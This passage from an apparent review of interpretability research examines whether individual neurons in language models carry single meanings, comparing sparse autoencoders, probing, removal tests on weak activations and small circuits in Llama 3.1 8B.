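Even a high score could mislead. Bricken and colleagues point out that the scoring combined the passages that activated a neuron most strongly with random text. If the neuron seldom fires, a description then needs only to separate large activations from zero. For example, if half the test tokens leave a neuron at zero and the other half produce activations spread evenly between 5 and 10, a predictor that correctly identifies when the neuron fires, but not how strongly, reaches a correlation of about 0.96. This test would contain no activations between 0 and 5, where the neuron's other features might appear.

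A neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning or because GPT-4 failed to find that meaning. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that contributes "John" in two unrelated contexts, a simple effect that an automated description of the neuron's inputs missed.

### Starting from the feature

In sparse probing, the researcher chooses a feature and then looks for the neurons that carry it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applies this method to more than 100 features, including a file's programming language, a verb's tense and a person's occupation, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could use at most k neurons, and varied k. The feature may have its own neuron if one neuron works about as well as many, but it is probably spread over several if the classifier keeps improving as k grows.

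They scored the classifiers by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and the recall R is the share of true cases it finds.

The phrase "social security" has been used as an example of a feature that several neurons carry together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the phrase makes up one in 100,000 phrases, and each of three neurons fires on it and on its own random 1% of all other phrases. A classifier that uses one neuron finds every case, but only 0.1% of its positive answers are correct, so its F1 is 0.002. All three neurons fire together on only one in a million other phrases, so a classifier that requires all three still finds every case, with a precision of 91% and an F1 of 0.95. Someone looking at the phrases that activate any one of these neurons would see a jumble that hardly ever included "social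 security".

Gurnee and colleagues found many such neurons in early layers, responding to large collections of unrelated phrases. They estimated from the sizes of weights and biases that the first quarter of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, broader properties such as "this is Python code" often seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a neuron of their own, while others split into finer features or showed no clear trend.

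A successful one-neuron classifier does not prove that the neuron has one meaning, because the result depends on the contrasting examples. If a probe for politicians contrasts their names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will do well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore write that the middle-layer neurons are only "seemingly" dedicated. Sparse probing is also limited to features that researchers think to look for.

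### Features that no neuron shows clearly

Sparse autoencoders learn features without being given a list of them. Bricken and colleagues trained one on the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model, and one of its 4,096 features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Subtracting the feature from the model's activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using the feature.

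To look for the feature among the neurons, they then checked the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic script, in a single example. Eighteen of its other examples were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The feature's direction had coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest by absolute value were negative. A negative coefficient means that the feature lowers the neuron's activation, an effect that can't be learned from passages on which the neuron fires strongly.

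Bricken and colleagues call the Arabic feature "effectively invisible" in an analysis of neurons. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature did respond to Arabic, but only as a small part of a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who read enough of that neuron's activations would come across Arabic, but would have no reason to treat it differently from the other languages or to connect it with the other neurons that carry the feature.

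Three other features gave similar results:

- **Hebrew.** No neuron had the main Hebrew characters among its top examples, and the best-matching neuron had a correlation of only 0.1 with the feature.
- **DNA sequences.** They made up a tiny part of what activated the best-matching neuron.
- **Base64.** The best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.18 with the feature. It responded to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

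The last case is interesting because the one-layer SoLU model of Elhage and colleagues had a neuron that seemed to fire specifically on base64. This is consistent with SoLU moving the feature onto a single neuron, but the models also differed in other ways, so one example cannot establish the cause.

Bricken and colleagues found close matches for all four features, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, in a second model trained from a different random start. The features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the researchers chose features they could check with simple rules about characters, so these four examples show that hidden features exist, not how common they are.

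The best-known case in image models is the set of extra curve detectors that fill the gaps between InceptionV1's curve neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found them by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers and testing the learned features on artificial curves with many angles and radii.

These extra detectors may be less hidden than the Arabic feature. A direction that combines neurons for two neighbouring angles can respond most strongly to an angle between them, and someone who understood both neurons could predict this. Gorton also studied a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty on total activation, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This suggests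 that the neuron combines two separate features, but it also shows that the list of features depends on how the researcher sets up the autoencoder. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a survey of the network.

### Comparing neurons with learned directions

To learn whether such examples are typical, researchers have compared samples of neurons with samples of learned directions. In Bricken and colleagues' study of the one-layer model, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid the SoLU study's reliance on strong activations, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from all of them. The rater scored how well an explanation fitted the passages and the unit's effects on the output. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater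 could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

The gap between features and neurons was smaller in a test of their effects on the output. The AI model Claude read a description of a unit and judged whether the unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained an autoencoder with about a million features on the residual stream halfway through the model and compared a random subset of the features with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The best-matching neurons they inspected had almost nothing in common with the features. They also had another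 Claude model describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

The low correlations are consistent with the neurons being readable, because many layers contribute to the residual stream and a feature there could be a sum of simple neurons. If 12 neurons vary independently and contribute equally to a feature, each has a correlation of about 0.29 with it. The model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages, might draw on separate neurons for different languages. The comparison of 100 neurons with 100 features is better evidence about readability, although it depends on how good the describing model was.

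Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) tested many more people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 participants for three online experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and collected 16,835 responses. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The units were neurons in half the trials and directions learned from the same layers' activations in the other half. In all three experiments, participants recognised the shared pattern more reliably for the learned directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

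Colin and colleagues learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method related to sparse autoencoders. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on these images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. Dividing a varied set of images into ten parts tends to make each part more uniform, whether or not the network uses the division. Colin and colleagues partly address this concern by requiring that the directions influence the network's decisions. They could address it further by applying the same procedure to a network with random weights.

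They also measured how closely the learned directions matched single neurons, with the score

(√p − L1/L2) / (√p − 1),

where p is the number of neurons, L1 is the sum of a direction's coefficients and L2 is its length. In a layer of 100 neurons, a direction that lies on one neuron scores 1, one spread evenly over 25 neurons scores about 0.56, and one spread evenly over all 100 scores 0. ResNet50's directions were more spread out than VGG16's. ResNet50 was the more interpretable network when participants judged learned directions, but judging neurons hid this difference. The finding that better image classifiers tend to have less interpretable neurons might therefore mean only that their features are more distributed.

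### Roles instead of topics

Goodfire's studies of November 2026 support a much more favourable view of neurons. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model, and examined what neurons do in the network before asking what the passages that activate them have in common. For an individual firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, and called this set of connections a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes", so two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both.

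Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had only a few modes.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages on which the neuron fired from random text, but random text is an easy contrast. Suppose that 90% of a neuron's firings have one meaning and 10% have another. With a description that omits the second meaning, the judge can still identify 90% of the passages on which the neuron fires. If it also rejects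 all the random passages, it scores 95% on a test with equal numbers of each. A description that is too broad can also score well. If a neuron fires only on text about Colorado but is described as firing on text about any American state, the judge will make few errors, because few random passages are about American states.

Simulation is a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues had one model predict a neuron's activation on each token from the neuron's description, then replaced the real activations with these predictions. At high activations, the predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could undo. This test uses the output of the model that contains the neuron, so it gives more weight to errors that affect that output.

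The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These descriptions were good enough to guide the writing of new text, unlike the BERT descriptions, which failed when the text changed. However, writing text to fit a description doesn't show what else would make the neuron fire.

Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of modes. The detection and simulation figures need the same comparison before they can count as evidence for the neuron axes in particular. A direction through a well-organised activation space can have a consistent theme, as in BERT, and an agent might describe it well enough to score highly on a detection test. If random directions scored much lower than neurons, that would be strong evidence that neurons are good units of description. If they scored about as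 well, the tests would mostly reflect the agents' skill.

Cammarata, a co-author of the study, gives a broader estimate in his essay, based on preliminary audits of another open model, Qwen3-32B. The estimate treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. If a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of these would have two jobs in total.

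Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines. His tools also sometimes overstated how mixed a neuron was. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", which one tool missed because it read only the preceding text. His 90% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.7%, because the OpenAI project required a description to predict activations closely, while an audit of a neuron's jobs does not.

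testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the lesson of BERT against both Goodfire studies. The author asks what text the researchers sampled, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such text matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

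### Why the results differ

The largest contrast is between the one-layer study and the Goodfire study, whose methods differ in almost every respect.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer with 512 ReLU neurons | Large mixture-of-experts model with SwiGLU neurons |
| Activations | Sampled evenly across the whole range | Mostly the strongest 3% at each end |
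| Describer | One person; Claude in automated tests | AI agents that run experiments |
| A single meaning | One explanation that fits the passages and the effects on output | One role in the surrounding circuits |

Model size could explain much of the gap. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, the best code gives each underlying variable its own neuron when there are enough neurons and spreads the variables over many when there are too few. A layer of 512 neurons probably has too few for the Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and everything else in its training text. A large model may have enough, though it also learns far more features, and nobody knows how many. The proof that variables align with neurons also assumes that activations are never negative, which holds for ReLU neurons but not for SwiGLU.

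Where researchers look for features also matters. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She thinks the residual stream needs compression much more, and that compressing features everywhere would cause too much interference. This could explain why Templeton and colleagues found many features in the residual stream that matched no neuron, even if the neurons themselves were simple. The Arabic feature is harder to reconcile with her claim because it came from the MLP activations of a one-layer model, which would have to be atypical for the claim to hold.

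The two methods could give opposite verdicts on the same neuron. If a neuron's activations fit a simple description in the top three of the 11 intervals but follow no clear pattern in the other eight, a rater who samples all 11 would call it uninterpretable, while a rater who sees only strong activations would call it interpretable. Both would be correct about the activations they examined. How much the disagreement matters in practice depends on how much the model relies on the weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that removing most of them has only modest effects.

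Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can also depend on how a single meaning is defined. A rater who sees cat faces and car fronts may call a neuron polysemantic, while one who has traced its circuits may find that it always detects the same V shape. Defining meanings by their role in the network can reveal a connection that readers of the passages would miss, but it is not always more lenient, since it would also separate two firings on the same topic if different neurons used them.

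Running the 2026 agents on the 2023 one-layer model would help separate these explanations. If the median neuron remained unintelligible, the better results in Qwen would have to come mostly from the model. If the agents described most neurons well, the earlier rater had probably missed a lot. Bricken and colleagues have already found some features in the one-layer model that no single neuron clearly shows, so one could also check whether any of the agents' descriptions mentioned them.

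### What accurate descriptions can leave out

Researchers may be able to read some distributed information from neuron descriptions. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher who saw which neurons were active could then guess what they contributed together.

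In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text, based on what made the neurons fire and what they added to the output. These neurons generally worked better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine weak signals from many activations, so part of its advantage might come from distributed features. But it also learns from the labels exactly what counts as harmful, which a neuron description does not specify, so the gap alone does not measure what the neurons miss.

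The tests of neuron descriptions are all limited because they start from a neuron and examine which text activates it. In the one-layer model, "text in languages other than English" might be a very good description of the neuron closest to the Arabic feature. A judge could use this description to predict most of the neuron's strong activations, and an agent could use it to write Russian or Korean text that made the neuron fire. The descriptions of all 512 neurons could pass these tests even if none mentioned Arabic.

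## Removal tests: how much of the loss depends on weak activations

People and AI agents describe neurons mainly from their strong activations, where a clear meaning is easiest to find. If a model also keeps essential features in weak activations, deleting those activations should make its predictions worse. Researchers have tried this on many ordinary language models and found that large deletions do surprisingly little damage. This is evidence against essential features in weak activations, but its strength depends on how researchers measure the damage and where the features are.

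### Keeping only the strongest neurons

For each token, the researcher computes all the activations in every MLP layer, ranks them by absolute value within the layer, and sets all but the strongest to zero before the layer's last matrix projects them back down. The researcher then compares the model's loss with that of the intact model. The ranking changes from token to token, so a neuron whose activation is set to zero on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The test therefore doesn't identify neurons that the model could do without.

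Keeping only the most active neurons should badly damage a thinly spread feature. In the earlier example, a feature of strength 1 is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, each of which carries about 0.03. On a token where 320 other neurons are more active, keeping the top 320 deletes the feature entirely. On a token where nothing else is active, the test keeps 320 of the feature's own neurons, and a later layer that reads the whole direction receives 320 × 0.001, or 0.32, instead of 1. If a model relied heavily on many such features, its loss should rise steeply.

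Tigges and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model sends a token to a few selected experts, which have 4,096 neurons in total, and to a shared expert that processes every token. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) and left the shared expert untouched, the loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons are "functionally sparse" and that a neuron exerts most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

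A model probably wouldn't tolerate this along arbitrary axes. Coordinates along random axes tend to be normally distributed, in which case the largest 7.8% contain only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Deleting the rest would remove most of the layer's activity. Running the same test after a random rotation would show how much of the tolerance depends on the neuron axes.

However, the 7.8% figure leaves out the shared expert. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai included it in a follow-up study announced on LessWrong. By that count, Tigges and colleagues kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise. These percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons, so the model needed roughly 550 neurons per layer. The 320 expert neurons were enough only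 because the shared expert was also left intact.

### How much damage is 2.9%?

A small rise in loss can represent a large setback, because loss falls slowly as developers spend more computing power on training. As an illustration, suppose that loss L depended on training compute C as

L ∝ C^(−0.05),

with no floor below which it could not fall. A model whose loss is 2.9% higher would then match one trained with 1.029^(−20), or about 0.56, times the compute. Deleting the weak activations would be equivalent to training the model with about 44% less compute.

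Real loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the floor made up half the loss and the same exponent applied to the rest, the 2.9% rise would be 5.8% of the reducible loss, equivalent to cutting compute by about 68%. But a curve with a floor may also have a steeper exponent, and with 0.1 instead of 0.05 the cut would be about 43%. These compute estimates are not measurements of Qwen, but they suggest that a 2.9% rise is too large to dismiss.

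The damage probably doesn't come evenly from all the deleted activations. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports what happened to another mixture-of-experts model as the researchers deleted more and more of its weakest SwiGLU activations:

| Share deleted | Loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6369 | – |
| 20% | 2.6370 | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 2.6405 | 0.14% |
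| 70% | 2.6616 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 2.7056 | 2.6% |

Deleting the weaker half of the activations added less than 0.004 nats to the loss, but deleting the next 30% added another 0.065. Any features that existed only in the weaker half therefore contributed little to this model's average performance. But a researcher who accepts a loss increase of nearly 3% may also be deleting activations of moderate strength that the model uses.

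The same paper tests a design that combines SwiGLU neurons with neurons that square the output of a ReLU. About 86% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, yet this model's loss was 2.628, slightly lower than the SwiGLU model's. An activation of zero adds nothing to the layer's output, so the model predicted well without constant faint activity from these neurons.

Deleting weak activations could harm predictions even if they carried no information about the text. If a neuron's weak activations average slightly above or below zero, setting them to zero changes the layer's output by a constant amount, and these changes could add up across thousands of neurons. Replacing each deleted activation with the neuron's average weak activation would avoid this problem, and any remaining damage would be better evidence that the model uses the variation in weak activations.

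### Damage that the average conceals

Average loss can also hide damage to a particular ability. Deleting the weak activations in Qwen impaired reasoning, which Tigges and colleagues restored with "double-negative" activations. The term seems to refer to cases where a SwiGLU neuron's gate and up values are both negative, making their product positive.

Double-negative activations are nearly always weak, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. A double-negative activation would need an up value of about −20 to be as strong as an activation with a gate value of 3 and an up value of −2. A researcher who deletes the weakest activations will therefore delete most double-negative ones, whatever they contribute.

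Weak activations can still be informative, as in the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined. But weakness doesn't explain why double-negative activations in particular would matter for reasoning, because activations are equally weak when the gate value is negative and the up value is positive.

Reasoning can deteriorate with little change in loss because a single mistake may ruin a long answer. Suppose a solution takes 200 tokens and any wrong token spoils it. If the intact model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong, it completes about 82% of solutions correctly. If deletion raises the error rate to 1%, it completes about 13%, yet the average loss on the correct tokens rises by only about 0.009 nats, much less than 2.9% of a typical loss.

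Researchers also usually measure loss on existing text, so they don't see how deletion changes what a model writes. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, deleted weak activations and measured accuracy on test questions instead. They compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, only one of which was trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version tolerated deletion slightly better on school mathematics problems, and moderate deletion improved its answers to questions about common misconceptions. On a general knowledge test, however, its accuracy fell more sharply than the other version's. It tended to write longer answers as more activations were deleted, and these ran into the experiment's length limit.

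The share of neuron activations a model can lose without becoming much less accurate can vary widely between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, Szatkowski and colleagues could delete 83% of activations while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations. On questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to, they could delete only 51%.

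Two deletions that raise average loss equally can damage different abilities. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* compares two such deletions. The first zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons, and the models became much worse at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The second did the same to many more neurons of a different kind, until average loss had risen by the same amount. It left grammar largely intact but did more damage than the first on tests of other abilities.

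Goodfire's 2.9% therefore needs a breakdown by ability and by kind of text. When testingthewaters asked what text Goodfire had sampled, they also suggested testing system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, and rare tokens that make models behave oddly. Both are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could handle them much worse after deletion without a noticeable change in its average loss.

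### Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' removal result comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token.

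In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was still about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other families, though by much less:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
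|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase may come from how inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute rise. If a small model had a loss of 3 nats and a large one 2 nats, the limit would allow rises of 0.087 and 0.058 nats. A fixed limit in nats would probably reduce the gap in Gemma 3, although the choice of limit seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

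The falling share is consistent with stronger evidence from Szatkowski and colleagues, who studied Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the largest share of activations they could delete while keeping at least 99% of a model's original accuracy. Larger models tended to tolerate more deletion, though size alone did not determine how much. In an earlier Qwen mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts tolerated deletion about as well as dense models did.

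Their rule for deleting activations differs from Goodfire's. For each token, they kept the strongest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total absolute activation. If a layer's activations were (6, −3, 0.6, 0.4) and the fraction was 0.9, they would keep 6 and −3. When few other neurons are active, this rule preserves more of a thinly spread feature than keeping a fixed number does. If the 1,000 neurons from the earlier example are equally active and nothing else is, the rule keeps 900 of them, so a later layer receives 0.9 of the feature's strength. Keeping a fixed 320 neurons leaves 0.32. So a model could pass their test even if it relies on thinly spread features when few other neurons are active.

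A falling share suggests that larger models concentrate their activity more, which should make individual neurons more useful to study. But to explain everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token, even accepting a 2.9% increase in loss, a researcher would have to account for about 286,000 neurons. Describing each in ten words would take nearly three million words, without explaining how the neurons work together.

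### Few neurons, single meanings and hidden features

The removal tests directly support only the claim that a model needs a small share of its neurons on each token, though that is still many neurons. They do not directly show that each of those neurons has one meaning, or that the deleted activations carry nothing important.

Removal tests do not show that neurons have single meanings, because a neuron can be among the strongest for different reasons on different tokens. *DUNE* (2026) describes such neurons in a version of the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to both web styling code and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A removal test would keep either neuron wherever it fired strongly enough. Tests of neuron descriptions address whether a neuron has a single meaning.

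Neurons in models with experts may also look more specialised than they are. A router sends each token to only some of the experts, so each expert's neurons receive only a selection of the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation in these models therefore came from grouping the tokens. This may not apply to the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on which token the router receives.

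Weak activations may matter less than strong ones. Cammarata finds that a neuron's weak activations mostly add related topics, as in his *Titanic* neuron. But he studied neurons individually, and a feature spread over hundreds of neurons would be hard to recognise in any one of them.

Deleting a feature that appears in little of the text could also have little effect on the average loss. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the one-layer model's training tokens, so if deleting its feature raised the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, the average would rise by only 0.0013 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats, so deletion could do this much damage to more than 40 equally rare features without exceeding that rise. Measuring the loss on Arabic text separately, before and after deletion, would reveal the damage.

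A researcher who studies neurons one at a time can also miss a feature carried by strong activations. If other features made all 27 of the Arabic feature's main neurons strongly active on the same token, deleting only weak activations would leave most of the feature in place and barely change the loss.

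## Circuit tests: whether small groups of neurons carry a computation

Removal tests measure how many neurons a model needs to keep its average loss low. In a circuit test, researchers instead pick one task, such as matching a verb to its subject, and look for the smallest group of neurons that can do it. They choose neurons by their influence on the answer rather than how strongly they fire, so a neuron that fires weakly can qualify if later layers depend on it. Researchers have found such groups, some of them very small, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers and about 459,000 MLP neurons. It is less clear how much of the model's behaviour works this way.

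### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues judge a circuit by two measures, both based on a score m for how well the model does the task. For verbs, m is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is the number that a model gives a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. The researcher averages m over many sentences with the whole model M working, with only the circuit C working, with everything except C working, and with nothing working (∅). "Not working" means that the researcher fixes a part's activation at its average. Then

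Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(everything except C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores "are" 5 points higher than "is", and the model with every component disabled scores it 1 point higher. If the circuit alone scores "are" 4.6 points higher, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores it 1.4 points higher, the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1.

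Completeness is more useful than faithfulness for detecting hidden features. Suppose a model can choose the right verb using either ten neurons or a feature spread over a thousand others. The ten neurons would have a faithfulness of 1, so a researcher might mistake them for the whole mechanism. With those neurons removed, the model would still choose correctly using the spread feature, so the completeness would also be 1 instead of 0.

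Good values on both measures are therefore evidence against a hidden feature outside the circuit, at least for this task. They don't rule out a feature spread over the neurons inside the circuit. They also cover only what m measures, so a circuit that made both "are" and "is" extremely unlikely would still count as perfectly faithful if the difference between their logits was right.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

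Arora and colleagues tested verb agreement with four sentence templates. The simplest contrasts "The parents" with "The parent". A harder one begins "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must be singular although the nearest noun is plural. For each template, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the hidden activations, before the projection back down, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than equally good ones built from the layer's output. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results. Earlier comparisons based on the output had therefore made neurons look much worse than they are. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the privileged basis of the hidden activations. But the hidden activations and the output also differ in other ways, such as their length, so randomly rotating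 the hidden activations would test this explanation more cleanly.

The size of a circuit also depends on how well researchers can rank neurons by influence. Removing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would be slow, so they estimate each neuron's influence from a gradient, which measures how much the score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A common method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two values of the activation. It took ten backward passes through the network in this study, and it can be noisy in deep models.

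A newer method, RelP, needs only one pass. For each input, it treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, which makes the gradient easier to interpret. SwiGLU neurons need a further correction because each activation is a product. In the earlier example, where g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7, but multiplying each factor by its gradient credits 5.7 each to g and u, for a total of 11.4. RelP therefore halves the gradient. These simplifications affect only the ranking, because Arora and colleagues evaluate the chosen circuits in the original model.

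With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons with Integrated Gradients, but RelP removed this difference. Using neurons also avoids the error that autoencoders introduce when they reconstruct activations.

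Even a small set of neurons can be connected in complicated ways. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 most influential neurons, removed connections between them, and found that they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

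Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Other researchers had found groups of learned features for these steps in a different model, and Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether they could find groups of neurons for them too.

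For the Dallas question, the researchers kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. The trace yielded 257 neurons, and they picked 23 whose descriptions, taken from an earlier automated project, were particularly meaningful.

| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
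|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States in English or in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's answer in a way that fitted their supposed role. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. The sixth, the "state" group, did not change the top answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group had a large effect across all 50 questions, and in most of them it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from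 "Austin" to "Texas".

These results are impressive for single neurons and go beyond matching descriptions to passages. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and they chose the multiplier for each group. Applying the same procedure to random groups from the other 234 neurons would show how often a group with no obvious theme changes the answer just as much.

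Neither description in the "Dallas" group singles out Dallas. This may not matter here, because any sign of a Texan city leads to the right state. If the question were about the mayor of Dallas, the model would have to distinguish the city from Houston, and these two descriptions would not explain how.

The 0.5% threshold also excludes any feature spread thinly across many neurons. If a feature supplied half of the combined logits through 1,000 neurons, each neuron would contribute about 0.05%, a tenth of the threshold. The trace would omit this feature even if the 257 neurons were all important.

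### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Researchers chose the verb agreement and state capital tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that a model repeatedly uses together, and only then worked out what the groups do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, with smaller additions such as code and quiz questions.

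For each passage, Shilov and colleagues multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the likeliest next token's log-probability, and kept the five neurons per layer with the largest results. They then linked two neurons if they appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than chance would predict. For example, if two neurons are each among the top five on 1% of the ten million passages, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a link would require about 1,250 joint appearances. They used a standard algorithm to divide the network of links into "communities", ran it at six settings from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

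They tested each community on new passages by setting neurons to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero if the predictions stay the same. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to 50%. A community explains a set of layers on a given passage if it passes three tests:

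- **Necessity.** Removing the community's neurons from those layers causes a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers causes a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the community, causes a divergence of at least 0.7.

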